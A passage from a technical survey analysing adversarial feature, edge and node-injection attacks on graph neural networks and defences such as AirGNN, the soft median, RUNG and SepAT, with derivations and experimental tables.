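In each test, altered nodes had a higher β than normal nodes. On Cora, the residual connection had an average weight of 1.3% in attacked nodes and 7.8% in normal ones. But normal nodes on Cora still took 92% of their values from the average, so AirGNN smoothed most consistent nodes, unlike in the example. The residual connection had several times more weight in attacked nodes than in noisy ones (1.3% against 0.2% on Cora). The attack changed 80 entries in a paper with about 19 words, and a more natural-looking attack would presumably raise the residual weight further.

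The residual connection moves every node above the threshold by the same distance, whether altered or normal, because the residual weight times the deviation equals γλ. The size of β can also mislead, since a smaller residual weight in an altered node does not mean that its input moves it less.

Nettack computed its changes on a linear model that has no β, so the attack was transferred and did not test what an attacker targeting AirGNN could do. According to the notes to the code, AirGNN works well whether the attack comes before or after training, but the published experiments altered the features after training. Liu and colleagues also left open how AirGNN performs on heterophilic graphs, or when an attacker changes features and edges together.

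### A change that the whole neighbourhood shares

The weight βᵢ depends on the difference between a node's input and the average around it. If an attacker shifts both by the same amount, βᵢ doesn't change, so the node's output shifts by that amount too. This objection follows from the update rule, not from a published experiment.

AirGNN passes one attack pattern through without reducing it. Suppose the attacker adds a multiple of √(dᵢ + 1) to every node's row in X_in, which is the zero-frequency pattern of Â. If X shifts by the same pattern, neither term of AirGNN's objective changes, so the minimiser shifts by that pattern too. AirGNN is therefore no better than APPNP against this attack, since both have a gain of 1 at frequency zero.

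The attacker edits words, which the MLP then transforms into X_in. The same added word can affect two papers differently, so their rows of X_in are unlikely to shift by exactly the same amount. But adding typical words of one topic to every paper in a neighbourhood would probably push their rows in roughly the same direction.

An attacker can also succeed by altering a small group of nodes. In the earlier example, the target has three neighbours and a threshold of 0.5, and all values are 1 before the attack. If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 4, lowering the target alone by 4, to −3, fails because AirGNN brings it back to 0.33. With the same budget, the attacker can instead lower the target and all three neighbours by 2 each, to −1. Here we assume that the neighbours are not linked to each other and that each also has two untouched neighbours, which stay at 1.

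In the first round, the target's average is −1, the same as its input, so β = 0 and the target stays at −1. Its neighbours rise to −0.5 because of the honest nodes beyond them, and later approach −0.33. The target's deviation then climbs towards 0.5 but never exceeds it, so β stays at 0 and the target never moves. The threshold is meant to avoid unnecessary averaging at consistent nodes, but here it preserves the attacker's change. In APPNP with α = 0.1, the target would settle at 0.35, on the correct side.

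This outcome depends on how large the values are relative to the threshold. With honest values of 10, altered values of −10 and the same threshold, the target would recover to 8, because its deviation would soon be far above 0.5. The average β of 0.92 for normal nodes on Cora suggests that most deviations there are many times the threshold. If so, an attacker would need to alter a wider neighbourhood. On CiteSeer, where the average was 0.69 in the attack test, more nodes are probably close to the threshold or below it.

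### Averaging with a median

AirGNN adjusts how much of the usual weighted neighbourhood average to use. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaced that average with a soft median, which gives a neighbour less weight the further it is from the middle of the group.

For a node with several inputs, namely its own row and those of its neighbours, the method first takes the median of each column. It then computes the distance cⱼ of each input j from this row of medians, and weights the inputs by

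softmax(−cⱼ / (T√m))

where m is the number of columns and T is a setting called the temperature. The output is the weighted mean of the inputs. When T is close to zero, the output is the single input closest to the median. When T is very large, it is the ordinary mean. In a GCN, these weights also multiply the usual weights in Â.

With inputs of −4, 1, 1 and 1, the median is 1 and the altered value, −4, is 5 away from it. At T = 0.2, its weight is e⁻²⁵ times that of each of the others, so the output is practically 1, compared with −0.25 for the mean. The result is the same whether the altered value belongs to the node itself or to a neighbour.

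The standard measure of how many bad inputs such a method tolerates is its breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that an attacker must replace to move the output arbitrarily far. For the mean of n inputs it is 1/n, since one input is enough. Geisler and colleagues proved that for the soft median an attacker must replace ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ inputs, about half, which is the best possible.

| Links of the node | Inputs, with the node itself | Bad inputs that break the mean | Bad inputs that break the soft median |
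| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 6 |

If the attacker changes two of the four inputs in the example to −4, the median is −1.5 (taking the midpoint of the two middle values). All four inputs are equally far from the median, and the output is −1.5, which is on the wrong side.

The soft median followed the soft medoid, a similar method from *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) with the same breakdown point of one half. The soft medoid compares every input with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of neighbours. The soft median needs only each input's distance to the median, and Geisler and colleagues ran it on a graph of 111 million nodes.

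In tests on Cora-ML, attacks computed on a GCN changed 10% of the edges. The GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to between 62% and 66%, while the accuracy of Soft-Median-GDC, a network with the soft median, fell from 82.4% to between 75% and 77%. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes how Soft-Median-GDC first spreads each node's weights over the graph with PageRank and keeps the 64 largest, so it averages over more than direct neighbours. An attacker would then have to control about half of the total weight instead of half of the neighbours.

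The breakdown point guarantees only that false values cannot move the output arbitrarily far. A false value within the normal spread of a neighbourhood's values keeps a substantial weight, and several such values can shift the output. Geisler and colleagues warn that the breakdown point does not prove robustness to attacks and that their defence can give a false sense of security.

### Capping the pull of each link

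Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, showed that the soft median is closely related to a family of networks based on ℓ1 smoothing, which penalises unsquared differences across edges. Their main example is Elastic GNN (2021), which minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − (X_in)ᵢ‖² + c₁ Σ ‖Xᵢ/√dᵢ − Xⱼ/√dⱼ‖ + c₂ Σ ‖Xᵢ/√dᵢ − Xⱼ/√dⱼ‖²

The last two sums run over the edges, with weights c₁ and c₂. The norm in the middle term can be ℓ1 or ℓ2. With c₁ = 0, the objective has the same form as APPNP's. With c₂ = 0, the pull along each link has a fixed limit, however different its two nodes are, so one false link does limited harm. The soft median fits this family because a median minimises the sum of absolute differences.

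Hou and colleagues attacked ten or so networks by changing edges, with full knowledge of each defence. Elastic GNN, the soft median and TWIRLS (another network with an unsquared edge penalty) stood out from the rest, with very similar accuracy. All three failed badly at larger attack budgets, where their accuracy fell below that of an MLP.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to estimation bias. The pull of each false link is limited but never disappears, so the effects of many add up. To illustrate the bias, they drew honest points around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, added outliers around (8, 8), and estimated the centre of the honest points. For large samples, one can calculate the error of each estimate from these distributions.

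| Share of outliers | Error of the mean | Error of the ℓ1 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 1.7 | about 0.3 |
| 30% | 3.4 | about 0.7 |
| 45% | 5.1 | about 1.8 |

The ℓ1 estimate is much better at every level, but its error grows faster than the share of outliers. This is consistent with a breakdown point of one half, because the error can be large long before an attacker can make it unbounded.

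Their own network, RUNG, uses a penalty that rises like the ℓ1 penalty for small differences and becomes flat at a threshold t. For a link whose two nodes differ by y, after the division by √degree, the weight in the next round is

max(0, 1/y − 1/t)

Links with a difference above t get no weight, so false neighbours that are very different have no effect. In the simulation, this estimator stayed close to the true centre while outliers were a minority, but settled on the outliers once they were the majority.

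The table shows accuracy on attacked Cora-ML nodes when the attacker knows the defence and changes edges after training. The budget is a percentage of the target node's number of edges.

| Network | No attack | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 82.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Soft median | 80.0% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
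| RUNG with an ℓ1 penalty | 84.0% | 62.7% | 53.3% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

Many of these figures vary by around ten points between data splits, but the pattern is clear. An attacker who only adds links makes half of the target's neighbours false at a budget of 100%, and a majority false at 150%. The soft median's accuracy collapsed between those two budgets, as expected from its breakdown point. RUNG's accuracy did not collapse, but at the larger budgets it was no better than that of an MLP that ignores the links.

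Hou and colleagues also ran an injection attack, which is closer to a feature attack because the attacker adds new nodes to the graph and chooses their features. With 100 injected nodes on CiteSeer, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 28.1% for GCN, from 74.8% to 38.9% for the soft median and from 75.7% to 51.1% for RUNG.

### Where the cap sits

AirGNN uses the unsquared penalty to limit the influence of a node's input features, while Elastic GNN uses it to limit the influence of the node's links. The difference matters in a direct feature attack, which corrupts the node's input features but leaves its links intact.

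In Elastic GNN with c₂ = 0, a node's dᵢ neighbours can move it at most c₁√dᵢ from its input. If the attacker changes the input by more than that, unattacked neighbours cannot fully correct it, however many rounds follow. The c₂ term reduces this problem by adding a pull that grows with the difference between the node and its neighbours.

In RUNG the effect is stronger. The earlier node has three links, an input of −4 and neighbours at 1. With t = 2, one of the values that Hou and colleagues tried, all three links get a weight of zero, because each has a difference of 5/√3, or about 2.9. The node's output is then its own false input of −4. RUNG would classify it exactly as an MLP would, and the MLP was the most vulnerable network in Liu and colleagues' Nettack test. The altered node would also not affect its neighbours through these links. By this reasoning, RUNG should resist indirect feature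 attacks with large changes much better than direct ones.

The edge experiments also indicate how an attacker would adapt. Hou and colleagues found that the links attackers added against RUNG mostly joined nodes that differed only slightly, because other links had no effect. An attacker who can edit features does not have to search for such nodes. Small changes to a target's existing neighbours, each kept below t, would keep every link active and move the average towards the wrong class.

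## Perturbations that the filter lets through

GCN averaging, APPNP and AirGNN all pass the frequency-zero pattern at full size, no matter how many rounds they run. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani build their attack, SepAttack, on this pattern in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, a preprint of 29 October 2026 that has had little outside scrutiny.

### The largest shift of a linear GCN

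With W as the product of the layers' weight matrices, a feature change ΔX shifts the class scores of an L-layer GCN without ReLUs by

R = Âᴸ ΔX W

The attacker wants to make R as large as possible while keeping the Frobenius norm ‖ΔX‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, at most δ.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the eigenvectors of I − Â, with u₁ at frequency 0. Any change is a sum of these patterns, each paired with its own mix of words eᵢ:

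ΔX = u₁e₁ᵀ + … + uₙeₙᵀ, with ‖e₁‖² + … + ‖eₙ‖² = ‖ΔX‖_F² ≤ δ²

L rounds of averaging multiply the part at frequency λᵢ by (1 − λᵢ)ᴸ, and W turns its mix of words into class scores. The patterns are perpendicular, so the squared sizes add up:

‖R‖_F² = Σᵢ (1 − λᵢ)²ᴸ ‖Wᵀeᵢ‖²

Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of W, the most by which W can lengthen any mix of words, and let w₁ be the mix of length 1 that it lengthens by that much. Then ‖Wᵀeᵢ‖ is at most σ₁‖eᵢ‖. The squared gain is at most 1, so the total cannot exceed σ₁²δ². One change reaches this limit, by putting the whole budget at frequency 0 and on the words in w₁:

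ΔX* = δ u₁w₁ᵀ, where node i has the value √(dᵢ + 1) / √(Σⱼ (dⱼ + 1)) in u₁

On a connected graph with self-loops, every other frequency has a gain with absolute value below 1, so no other pattern across the nodes is as effective. Mafi and colleagues measure R by its largest singular value instead of its total size, which requires a longer proof, but they reach the same ΔX*.

The "separation" in the title refers to these two factors, one fixed by the degrees and the other by the weights. An attacker who has both can compute the attack directly, without a search. On Cora, dᵢ + 1 sums to about 13,566 over all nodes. With δ = 10, the attack changes the row of a paper with three links by a vector of length 0.17, and the row of a paper with 99 links by a vector of length 0.86.

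### What more layers or another filter would do

The largest shift is δσ₁, and the number of layers does not appear in it. Extra rounds can even make the attack relatively stronger. In the random graphs of Baranwal and colleagues with homophily 0.8, three rounds of averaging shrink the distance between the classes to 22% of its original value. A smooth change keeps its full size, so compared with that distance it is 4.6 times as large as before. (A deeper GCN also learns different weights, which this comparison leaves out.)

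The derivation works for any fixed filter. If the gain is g(λ) instead of (1 − λ)ᴸ, the largest shift is δσ₁ times the largest absolute value of g. For an MLP the gain is 1 everywhere, so with the same W its largest shift is also δσ₁. By this measure smoothing does not lower the worst case, but it reduces the number of ways to reach it. Against an MLP any distribution of the change over the nodes is equally good, while against a GCN the attacker has to edit the whole graph in a coordinated way.

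Changing the shape of the filter changes which attacks get through. The mid-pass filter of Huang and colleagues would block ΔX* completely, and so stop an attacker who edits every paper. But it keeps most of a change to a single node, which would help an attacker who edits only one paper.

### A large shift and a wrong prediction

A perturbation that maximises the size of R doesn't necessarily maximise the number of errors. For example, if two papers link only to each other, an attacker who divides the budget equally between them also creates a pattern at frequency 0 and causes the same total shift, δσ₁, but can change at most two predictions. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes a connected graph. Adding the same amount to all of a paper's class scores changes no prediction, however large the amount.

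Mafi and colleagues argue that the linear shift is an upper bound on the real one, because a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two values. That is true within one layer but can fail across two. For example, a network might have one feature x and two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, whose outputs it adds. The result is |x| with the ReLU and 0 without it, so raising x from 1 to 3 shifts the real output by 2, although the linear model predicts no shift. Multiplying δ by the largest singular value of each layer's weights would give a valid but looser bound. ΔX* is therefore the best attack on the linear model, and only experiments can show how well it works against a real GCN.

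### The attack on the whole graph

Mafi and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs with 16 hidden units on 10% of the nodes of each citation graph and averaged the results over five seeds. They tried both ΔX* and −ΔX* and kept the more harmful one, since a ReLU responds differently to increases and decreases in its input.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the GCN lost at δ = 10 under SepAttack and under two attacks that follow the gradient of the trained network. FGM takes one step along the gradient, as large as the budget allows. PGD-40 takes 40 smaller steps and scales the change back whenever it exceeds the budget.

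| Graph | Clean accuracy | SepAttack | FGM | PGD-40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 82.6% | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| CiteSeer | 74.6% | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.5% | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | 86.1% | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage than SepAttack on all four graphs, and FGM did more on two of them, so the paper's "worst case" is the worst case only for the linear model. SepAttack needs no gradients, though, and came within six points of FGM on every graph.

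The appendix tests whether both factors matter by replacing each with a random vector of the same length. The table gives the remaining accuracy at δ = 10.

| Graph | Both random | Smooth pattern, random words | Random pattern, words from w₁ | Both as in ΔX* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 82.6% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 65.4% |
| CiteSeer | 74.6% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 62.1% |
| Cora-ML | 85.4% | 85.4% | 74.3% | 28.1% |
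| PubMed | 86.1% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 42.4% |

These results fit the formula. A random mix of words barely changes the features along the few directions that affect the scores, so it did almost no harm even with a perfectly smooth pattern across papers. With the right words but a random pattern, the papers' changes partly cancel in the averaging. On a graph where every node has four links and there are no short loops, two rounds of averaging leave about 29% of the change's length. The third column of accuracies therefore also measures the effect of smoothing. On Cora-ML, smoothing limited the damage to 11 points when the pattern was random, compared with 57 when it was smooth.

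Random vectors are a weak baseline, though. A stronger one kept w₁ but gave every node the same change, regardless of its degree. At δ = 10, SepAttack was only 3 to 10 points more harmful than this baseline. The uniform pattern is close to the degree-weighted one. For example, in a graph where half of the nodes have two links and half have six, a uniform change keeps at least 98% of its length under any amount of averaging. Pushing all the nodes in the same direction thus accounts for most of the effect, and weighting by degree adds a little. On PubMed, a change spread uniformly over both papers and words was slightly more harmful than SepAttack at the largest budget, so w₁ is not always the best direction against a GCN with ReLUs.

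Mafi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could alter only 100 randomly chosen nodes. An adapted version of the attack beat the other simple attacks under this restriction. They describe this version as a heuristic without a proof that it is optimal.

### How large a budget of 10 is

A perturbation budget of 10 spread over Cora's 2,708 papers changes each paper's feature row by a typical length of 10/√2,708, or 0.19. For a 19-word paper, the row has length 4.4 with 0/1 entries, so the change is about 4% of it. If the network first rescales the row to sum to one, its length is only 0.23 and the change is about 84%.

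The published figures suggest that both cases occur in the paper. In the test of the two factors, an undefended GCN on Cora kept 65.4% accuracy under SepAttack at δ = 10. In the test of the training defence, it kept only 16.0% under the same attack and δ, although clean accuracy was almost identical (82.6% and 82.7%). On CiteSeer, accuracy under attack was 62.1% and 15.4%. The defence test used Kipf and Welling's split, which has fewer labelled nodes, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap. Rescaling the rows in one experiment but not the other would explain it.

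On Cora and CiteSeer, flipping one 0/1 entry adds exactly 1 to the squared norm, so Mafi and colleagues treat a squared budget of 100 as the counterpart of 100 flips. But ΔX* changes nearly all of Cora's 3.9 million entries by a typical amount of 0.005, which is impossible when each entry records only whether a paper contains a word. An attacker restricted to 100 whole flips could change the features of at most 100 papers, less than 4% of the graph, and could not come close to ΔX*, which changes all of them.

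A network that accepts only 0s and 1s would therefore be safe from ΔX* itself. Fractional features allow more perturbations. PubMed, for example, uses TF-IDF values, which weight the words in a paper by how rare they are elsewhere, but ΔX* usually makes some of these values negative, which no edit to a text can do. The attack is better suited to features such as sensor readings or transaction amounts.

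### Attacks on single targets

For one target t, the attacker wants to raise the score of a rival class c above that of the true class c₀. Mafi and colleagues derive the best change for this case too, and it again has two factors. One divides the change among nodes in proportion to their entries in row t of Âᴸ, which measure their influence on the target. The other divides it among words in proportion to W(·, c) − W(·, c₀). To attack 0/1 features, SepAttack multiplies the two factors for every permitted entry and flips the entries with the highest products.

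Mafi and colleagues attacked 40 test nodes per graph that the GCN had classified correctly, with five seeds. The baselines were Nettack and IG-Attack, which scores each flip by summing the gradients along the path from the old value to the new one. The table shows the share of targets that each attack made the GCN misclassify.

| Graph | Attack | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes | Time per target |
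| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | SepAttack, direct | 13.0% | 20.0% | 23.0% | 5 ms |
| Cora | Nettack, direct | 8.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 352 ms |
| Cora | IG-Attack, direct | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 154 s |
| Cora | SepAttack, indirect | 9.5% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 6 ms |
| Cora | Nettack, indirect | 6.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 407 ms |
| CiteSeer | SepAttack, direct | 8.5% | 14.0% | 19.5% | 12 ms |
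| CiteSeer | Nettack, direct | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 417 ms |
| CiteSeer | IG-Attack, direct | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 524 s |
| CiteSeer | SepAttack, indirect | 7.5% | 11.5% | 15.5% | 13 ms |
| CiteSeer | Nettack, indirect | 5.0% | 8.5% | 10.0% | 489 ms |

SepAttack had the highest success rate at every budget and was about 70 times faster than Nettack on Cora and 35 times faster on CiteSeer. Its lead on Cora was small, with 46 successes in 200 attacks (23.0%) against 39 (19.5%).

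SepAttack's lead over Nettack probably comes mostly from its greater knowledge of the network and looser restrictions, not from the theorem. For feature changes, Nettack scores a flip with the same product of influence and weight difference, so with the same weights and permitted words, both attacks would choose the same flips against a given rival class. But SepAttack reads the weights of the network under attack, while Nettack trains a substitute and may add only words that fit the paper's existing vocabulary. SepAttack's speed does come from the closed form, which leaves nothing to search.

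At least 77% of the Cora targets were still classified correctly after five words were changed. The experiment had no MLP as a control, so we can't tell whether smoothing was responsible. Many of these papers may have such clear vocabularies that changing five words would not have misled any classifier.

### Transfer to other architectures

SepAttack's pattern across the nodes comes from the node degrees, which are the same for every network on a given graph. Mafi and colleagues therefore expected their attack to transfer well between networks that also share w₁. They computed attacks on a GCN and applied them unchanged to GAT, APPNP, GraphSAGE and JKNet. The transfer ratio is the accuracy lost on the new network divided by the accuracy lost on the GCN.

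On the graphs with continuous features, the ratio was between 97.5% and 101.6% for Cora-ML and between 99.5% and 103.8% for PubMed. On Cora-ML, all four networks lost 56 to 58 points, including APPNP, so its residual connection and separate MLP gave no protection.

On the graphs with 0/1 features, SepAttack transferred much less well than PGD.

| Graph | Attack | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet |
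| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | SepAttack | 50% | 27% | 52% | 73% |
| Cora | PGD-40 | 79% | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| CiteSeer | SepAttack | 22% | 31% | 20% | 43% |
| CiteSeer | PGD-40 | 66% | 77% | 64% | 88% |

The paper's text gives the SepAttack ratios as 21% to 69%, slightly narrower than the range in its table. A ratio of 52% on APPNP means a loss of about nine points on Cora, and a ratio of 20% means a loss of 2.5 points on CiteSeer.

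Mafi and colleagues attribute the difference to the words, because networks of different types do not share w₁ on 0/1 features. This fits the results, since transfer varied from 20% to over 100% even though the pattern across nodes was the same in every test. It also weakens their abstract's claim that the near-perfect transfer is due to the graph-dependent factor. PGD and FGM, which do not use that factor explicitly, transferred just as well on the continuous graphs.

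The graph factor also differs slightly between architectures. GAT's attention weights sum to one at each node, so its averaging preserves a change that is equal at every node rather than one proportional to √(dᵢ + 1). The two patterns are similar enough that this probably makes little difference.

### The WebKB results

Mafi and colleagues also attacked GCNs on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, where linked pages mostly belong to different classes. Without an attack, the GCNs misclassified 38.4%, 47.1% and 59.5% of the test pages. At δ = 10, SepAttack's mean error rate exceeded the better gradient attack's by 6.5, 7.8 and 11.9 points. On Wisconsin, the rates were 73.7% for SepAttack and 65.9% for PGD.

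The Texas result is within the noise. The test set has about 37 pages, so 6.5 points is between two and three pages. PGD's results there also had a standard deviation of 22.3 points across the seeds. On Cornell, SepAttack beat PGD with all five seeds. PGD had the same budget, so it could in principle have found SepAttack's change or a better one. Its lower scores show that its search got stuck, but they don't show that the smooth pattern is the worst possible one on these graphs.

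The paper's explanation has a more serious fault. The largest eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix Â is exactly 1 on every graph, whatever its size or heterophily, as the paper proves in its appendix. Yet the paper reports values of about 2.23 on Wisconsin and 2.30 on Texas and Cornell, and concludes that the theory describes these graphs less completely than the citation graphs.

One possible cause is that the WebKB hyperlinks run in one direction. If the code kept the directions, the matrix was not symmetric, and its largest singular value could exceed 1 even though its eigenvalues could not. Suppose eight pages each link to a ninth, which links to no other page, and every page has a self-loop. One round of averaging then amplifies a change of length 1 on the ninth page to length √(8 × 1/2 + 1), or about 2.2. Whatever the cause, a matrix with the reported value is not the one in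 the theorem, so the WebKB runs show only that the attack can work there in practice.

### Training against the attack

Mafi and colleagues turn the closed form into a defence, SepAT, which trains a GCN to give stable outputs under ΔX*. The training loss is the usual classification loss with weight decay, plus a penalty:

(α/m) Σᵤ ( ‖f(X + ΔX*)ᵤ − f(X)ᵤ‖² + ‖f(X − ΔX*)ᵤ − f(X)ᵤ‖² )

Here f(X)ᵤ is the network's output for node u, the sum runs over the m labelled nodes, and α = 0.25. The penalty covers both signs because the ReLU makes their effects different. Since w₁ changes with the weights, SepAT updates it at each training step with one quick matrix computation, whereas ordinary adversarial training has to search for a new attack at each step. The budget in ΔX* rises from 0 to 10 over the first 50 passes through the data, because applying the full penalty from the start made training unstable.

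Mafi and colleagues reject the simpler idea of penalising σ₁ itself, because scaling down all the weights shrinks the attack's effect and the margins between classes by the same factor, leaving every prediction as vulnerable as before.

The table compares GCNs with and without SepAT. The accuracy under attack is for SepAttack at δ = 10, with the more harmful sign.

| Graph | Clean, ordinary GCN | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary GCN | Attacked, SepAT |
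| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

On Cora and CiteSeer, SepAT recovered a good part of the lost accuracy and only slightly lowered accuracy on clean data, though the Cora network still lost half its accuracy under attack. On PubMed, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on clean data and raised it by 2.0 points under attack.

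Mafi and colleagues' explanation for PubMed is that SepAT addresses the direction w₁ but not the pattern across the nodes, which contributes about three quarters of the damage on graphs with continuous features. This is hard to reconcile with the penalty, which uses all of ΔX*, including that pattern. Another possible reason is that few nodes are labelled. With 20 labelled nodes per class, the penalty covers 60 of PubMed's 19,717 papers, compared with 140 of Cora's 2,708.

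The larger gap in the evidence is that SepAT was tested only against the attack used in its training, which Mafi and colleagues list as a limitation. An attacker who knows about SepAT could keep the smooth pattern and switch to the second singular direction of W, which may be nearly as harmful as the first, or keep w₁ and choose a slightly rougher pattern. A pattern at frequency 0.05 keeps 90% of its size after two rounds of averaging, and one at 0.18, about the average frequency of Cora's class patterns, keeps 67%. The simplest check would be to run PGD against the SepAT networks, since PGD was stronger than SepAttack against every ordinary GCN in the citation-graph tests.

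### Other attacks that exploit smoothness

It is unrealistic to assume that an attacker can edit every node of a citation graph, but realistic when one person supplies the whole graph. In skeleton-based action recognition, the nodes are the joints of a human body, the edges are bones, and the features are the joints' positions over time. Whoever submits the recording controls all of it. A perturbation at frequency 0 of the ordinary Laplacian, without degree weighting, then moves the whole body sideways.

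In *Fourier Analysis on Robustness of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2023) used PGD to attack networks that recognise human actions from skeleton data. At the smallest of three attack budgets, the accuracy of ST-GCN, a standard model, fell from 85.3% to 26.3%. After adversarial training with PGD, its accuracy was 79.8% on clean data and 74.6% under the same attack.

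Earlier research on image classifiers found that adversarial training protects them against high-frequency changes but makes them more vulnerable to low-frequency ones, such as fog. Tanaka and colleagues found no such trade-off in skeleton networks. That is mildly encouraging for training defences like SepAT. However, these networks classify whole skeletons, not single nodes, and the study trained against PGD, which searches all frequencies.

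Attackers have also moved to low frequencies when a defence blocked the high ones. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports this for edge attacks on SVD-GCN, which truncates the adjacency matrix as TSVD does. Attacks designed against SVD-GCN disturbed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on an ordinary GCN did. Some effective attacks on the ordinary GCN were also low-frequency. "Frequency" there refers to singular values of the adjacency matrix, not to patterns in the features, so this is a parallel rather than a direct test.

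An attacker can also make false features look smooth by injecting new nodes into the graph. Some defences discard links between dissimilar nodes, which catches crude injections. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) adds a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity between each injected node and its neighbours, so that these defences keep the links. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) generates the injected features with a Bayesian method that preserves this similarity without a substitute model, and reports strong results against networks with and without such defences.

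Attacks that keep each node similar to its neighbours are hard to filter out, but they can't give a node extreme values. This restriction is often worthwhile for an attacker targeting an averaging network, because averaging works best against extreme values at isolated nodes.

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) derives a closed form for node injection that closely resembles the separation theorem. The injected nodes have all-zero features and affect the network only through their weighted links. In a two-layer linear GCN, each injected node gathers the features of the real nodes it touches in the first layer and returns the mixture to them in the second. If the matrix B holds the weights of the new links, this adds BBᵀXW to the class scores. When the Frobenius norm of B is limited to Δ, the shift is largest if each injected node's link weights are proportional to p, the dominant eigenvector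 of (XW)(XW)ᵀ, which has one entry per real node. The attacker doesn't need to know W, because replacing XW with the network's outputs from a single query gives a good approximation.

The best links here depend on the data, whereas SepAttack's best pattern depends only on the degrees. But the new term is Δ²ppᵀXW, the strongest component of the unsmoothed class scores, scaled up, so adding it may leave many predictions unchanged or even make them more confident. Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge that their method does not control the direction of the shift, but they measured consistent losses of performance across several tasks, including ones that predict a number for a whole graph. Those tasks have no class boundary to cross, so any large shift in the output is an error, and maximising the size of the shift is the right objective for an attack.

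## How changes to a few nodes reach many

The smooth change in the separation theorem requires an attacker who can edit the whole graph. An attacker who controls only a few nodes relies on averaging to spread the change to others. Suppose that every node has four links, the graph has no short loops, and the attacker adds 1 to one feature of one node. After two rounds of averaging, 0.2 remains on that node, each of its four neighbours has 0.08, and each of the 12 nodes two links away has 0.04. These amounts add up to 1, so averaging has moved 80% of the change from the altered node to the 16 nodes around it.

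An MLP passes no information between nodes, so any error that a feature attack causes at a node with unchanged features is due to averaging.

### Influence and column sums

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, measure the influence of node y on node x by how much a small change in y's input features changes x's output. They sum the derivatives of each of x's outputs with respect to each of y's input features, then divide by the total of these sums over all nodes, so that the influences on x add up to 1.

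They proved that in a GCN that weights a node and its neighbours equally, this influence equals, in expectation, the probability that a random walk of L steps from x ends at y. At each step the walk stays where it is or moves to a neighbour, with the same probability for every option. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that every path through the ReLUs is open with the same probability, whatever the input. Even so, the influence maps of trained GCNs looked much like random walks.

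The random-walk matrix M has the entry M(i, j) = 1/(dᵢ + 1) if j is i itself or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The probabilities for L steps are the entries of Mᴸ. Row x of Mᴸ lists how much each node contributes to x's average, and its entries sum to 1. Column y lists how much y contributes to the average of every node. If an attacker adds ε to a feature of y, the average at x moves by Mᴸ(x, y) × ε, and the total movement over the whole graph is

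ε × Σₓ Mᴸ(x, y)

The sum of a node's column in Mᴸ therefore measures its total reach. Each of the n rows sums to 1, so the column sums add up to n and average 1, however many rounds there are. More rounds do change how the reach is divided among the nodes. On a connected graph, the column sum of node i approaches (dᵢ + 1) divided by the average of d + 1 over all nodes, so nodes with more neighbours end up with more reach.

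The usual GCN uses Â instead of M, where Âᴸ(x, y) = Mᴸ(x, y) × √((dₓ + 1)/(d_y + 1)). These entries are equal when x and y have the same number of links.

### A star with one hub and five leaves

In a star graph with five leaves, each leaf links only to the hub. With self-loops, the hub averages six values and each leaf averages two. The table shows how much a change of 1 moves each node's average after two rounds of averaging.

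| Altered node | Hub | Altered leaf | Each other leaf | Column sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub | 0.44 | – | 0.33 | 0.44 + 5 × 0.33 = 2.11 |
| One leaf | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.11 + 0.33 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.78 |

A change at the hub has 2.7 times the total effect of the same change at a leaf, because the leaves have no other neighbours to offset it. The hub's advantage is smaller with Â instead of M, where the totals are 1.41 for the hub and 0.86 for a leaf. A residual connection makes little difference to the totals, which are 2.15 and 0.77 under APPNP's rule with α = 0.1 and many rounds of averaging with M.

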